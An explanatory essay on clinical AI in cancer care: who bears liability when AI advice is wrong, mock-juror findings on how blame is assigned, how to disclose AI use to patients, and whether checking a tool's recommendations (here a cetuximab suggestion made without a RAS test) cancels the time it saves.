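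Sermo, a company that runs a network for doctors, describes the case law on AI liability in 2026 as thin in *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* It expects courts to follow malpractice cases about electronic records, which focused on how the doctor interpreted and acted on the software's output. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) finds it unclear in the United States who must validate models and who must pay when something goes wrong. In Europe, *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) argues that AI unsettles the usual ways of attributing fault.

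Experiments with potential jurors give some idea of how people assign blame. In one experiment on AI treatment advice, described by HealthExec, participants judged doctors less liable if they had given standard care, and also less liable if they had followed the AI. Doctors who rejected the AI's nonstandard advice and gave standard care got no extra protection from liability by using the AI.

In the other experiments, a radiologist missed a diagnosis. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, participants blamed the radiologist more if an AI had found the abnormality, and less if they learned how accurate the AI was. In a later study, a radiologist missed a brain haemorrhage that the AI had flagged, and a clot-dissolving drug made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*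 (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once.

These experiments used imaginary cases, and real jurors hear expert witnesses. If people judge treatment decisions similarly, an oncologist who overrides a tool is most likely to be blamed when the tool turns out to be right. A dated provisional decision, a written reason and the hospital's audit results would help show that the choice was reasonable. The experiments measured blame, not patient safety, so they don't justify following doubtful advice.

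The law may also discourage doctors from using good advice. A legal analysis quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* concludes that the safest use of medical AI is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. If a tool correctly recommended a new treatment before the guidelines did, following it would therefore be legally riskier for the oncologist. The tumour board can help, because its specialists test the evidence and document their reasons for departing from usual care.

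### What to tell the patient

ASCO's principles state that patients should be aware when AI plays a part in clinical decisions. But the Joint Commission and CHAI ask hospitals to notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and to obtain consent "where and when relevant". If the oncologist had chosen FOLFOX and cetuximab independently and the tool had agreed, ASCO's wording would still seem to apply, but a hospital could decide that the tool had not directly affected the woman's care.

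The safer course is to tell the patient about any tool the oncologist consulted about her treatment. The oncologist might say, "A computer program suggested a drug called cetuximab. It works only in some tumours and can do harm in others, so I've ordered a test, and our specialists will discuss the result before we choose." The patient then knows what the software contributed, what is still unknown and who will make the recommendation, which she would not learn from a general statement that the hospital uses AI.

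The patient may ask why the program chose cetuximab. The oncologist should admit that the reason is unknown and explain the medical case for and against the drug. Repeating the tool's own explanation could give her false confidence. The oncologist can also ask whether she has consulted a chatbot. Koopman notes that many patients already do, often with only part of the relevant information.

### Whether checking removes the benefit

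If clinicians must check every recommendation, the tool may save no time. Suppose it saves 10 minutes of preparation for each of 50 patients a month, or 500 minutes in total. A two-minute check for each patient takes 100 minutes. If 30 of the patients need another 20 minutes each, that adds 600 minutes, and the hospital loses 200 minutes a month overall.

But the oncologist would have to do much of the longer check even without the tool, confirming the RAS result, the DPYD result and the dose before prescribing this regimen. If those tasks take 12 of the 20 minutes, the tool adds only 8 minutes for each of the 30 patients. Checking then takes 340 extra minutes, and the tool still saves 160. With a less accurate tool or poorer records, the saving could disappear. Kurian also points out that AI scribes, which write clinical notes, have not reduced after-hours work, because clinicians spend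 the time saved on other patients and tasks.

Besides saving time, an AI tool may identify risks that a clinician would not have thought of. In *The Growing Role of AI in Cancer Care* (2026), the oncologist Maurie Markman argues that no oncologist can answer every question that a patient's drugs, other illnesses and tumour may raise. He compares using AI to asking a colleague in the corridor for an opinion. If the tool had flagged that a beef allergy can make cetuximab dangerous, the oncologist could have confirmed it from the label in a minute. Without that suggestion, the oncologist might never have thought to look. Such suggestions are worth having even if checking them takes extra time.

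The objection is strongest when checking means repeating the whole task. To be sure that a tool has omitted no suitable treatment, the oncologist has to go through all the options, which is what the tool was supposed to do. Hospitals can automate some of the more predictable checks. Ordinary code could withhold any recommendation containing cetuximab until the patient's record includes a complete RAS result. That rule would have stopped the advice in this case before the oncologist saw it, but someone would have to write a separate rule for the beef allergy.
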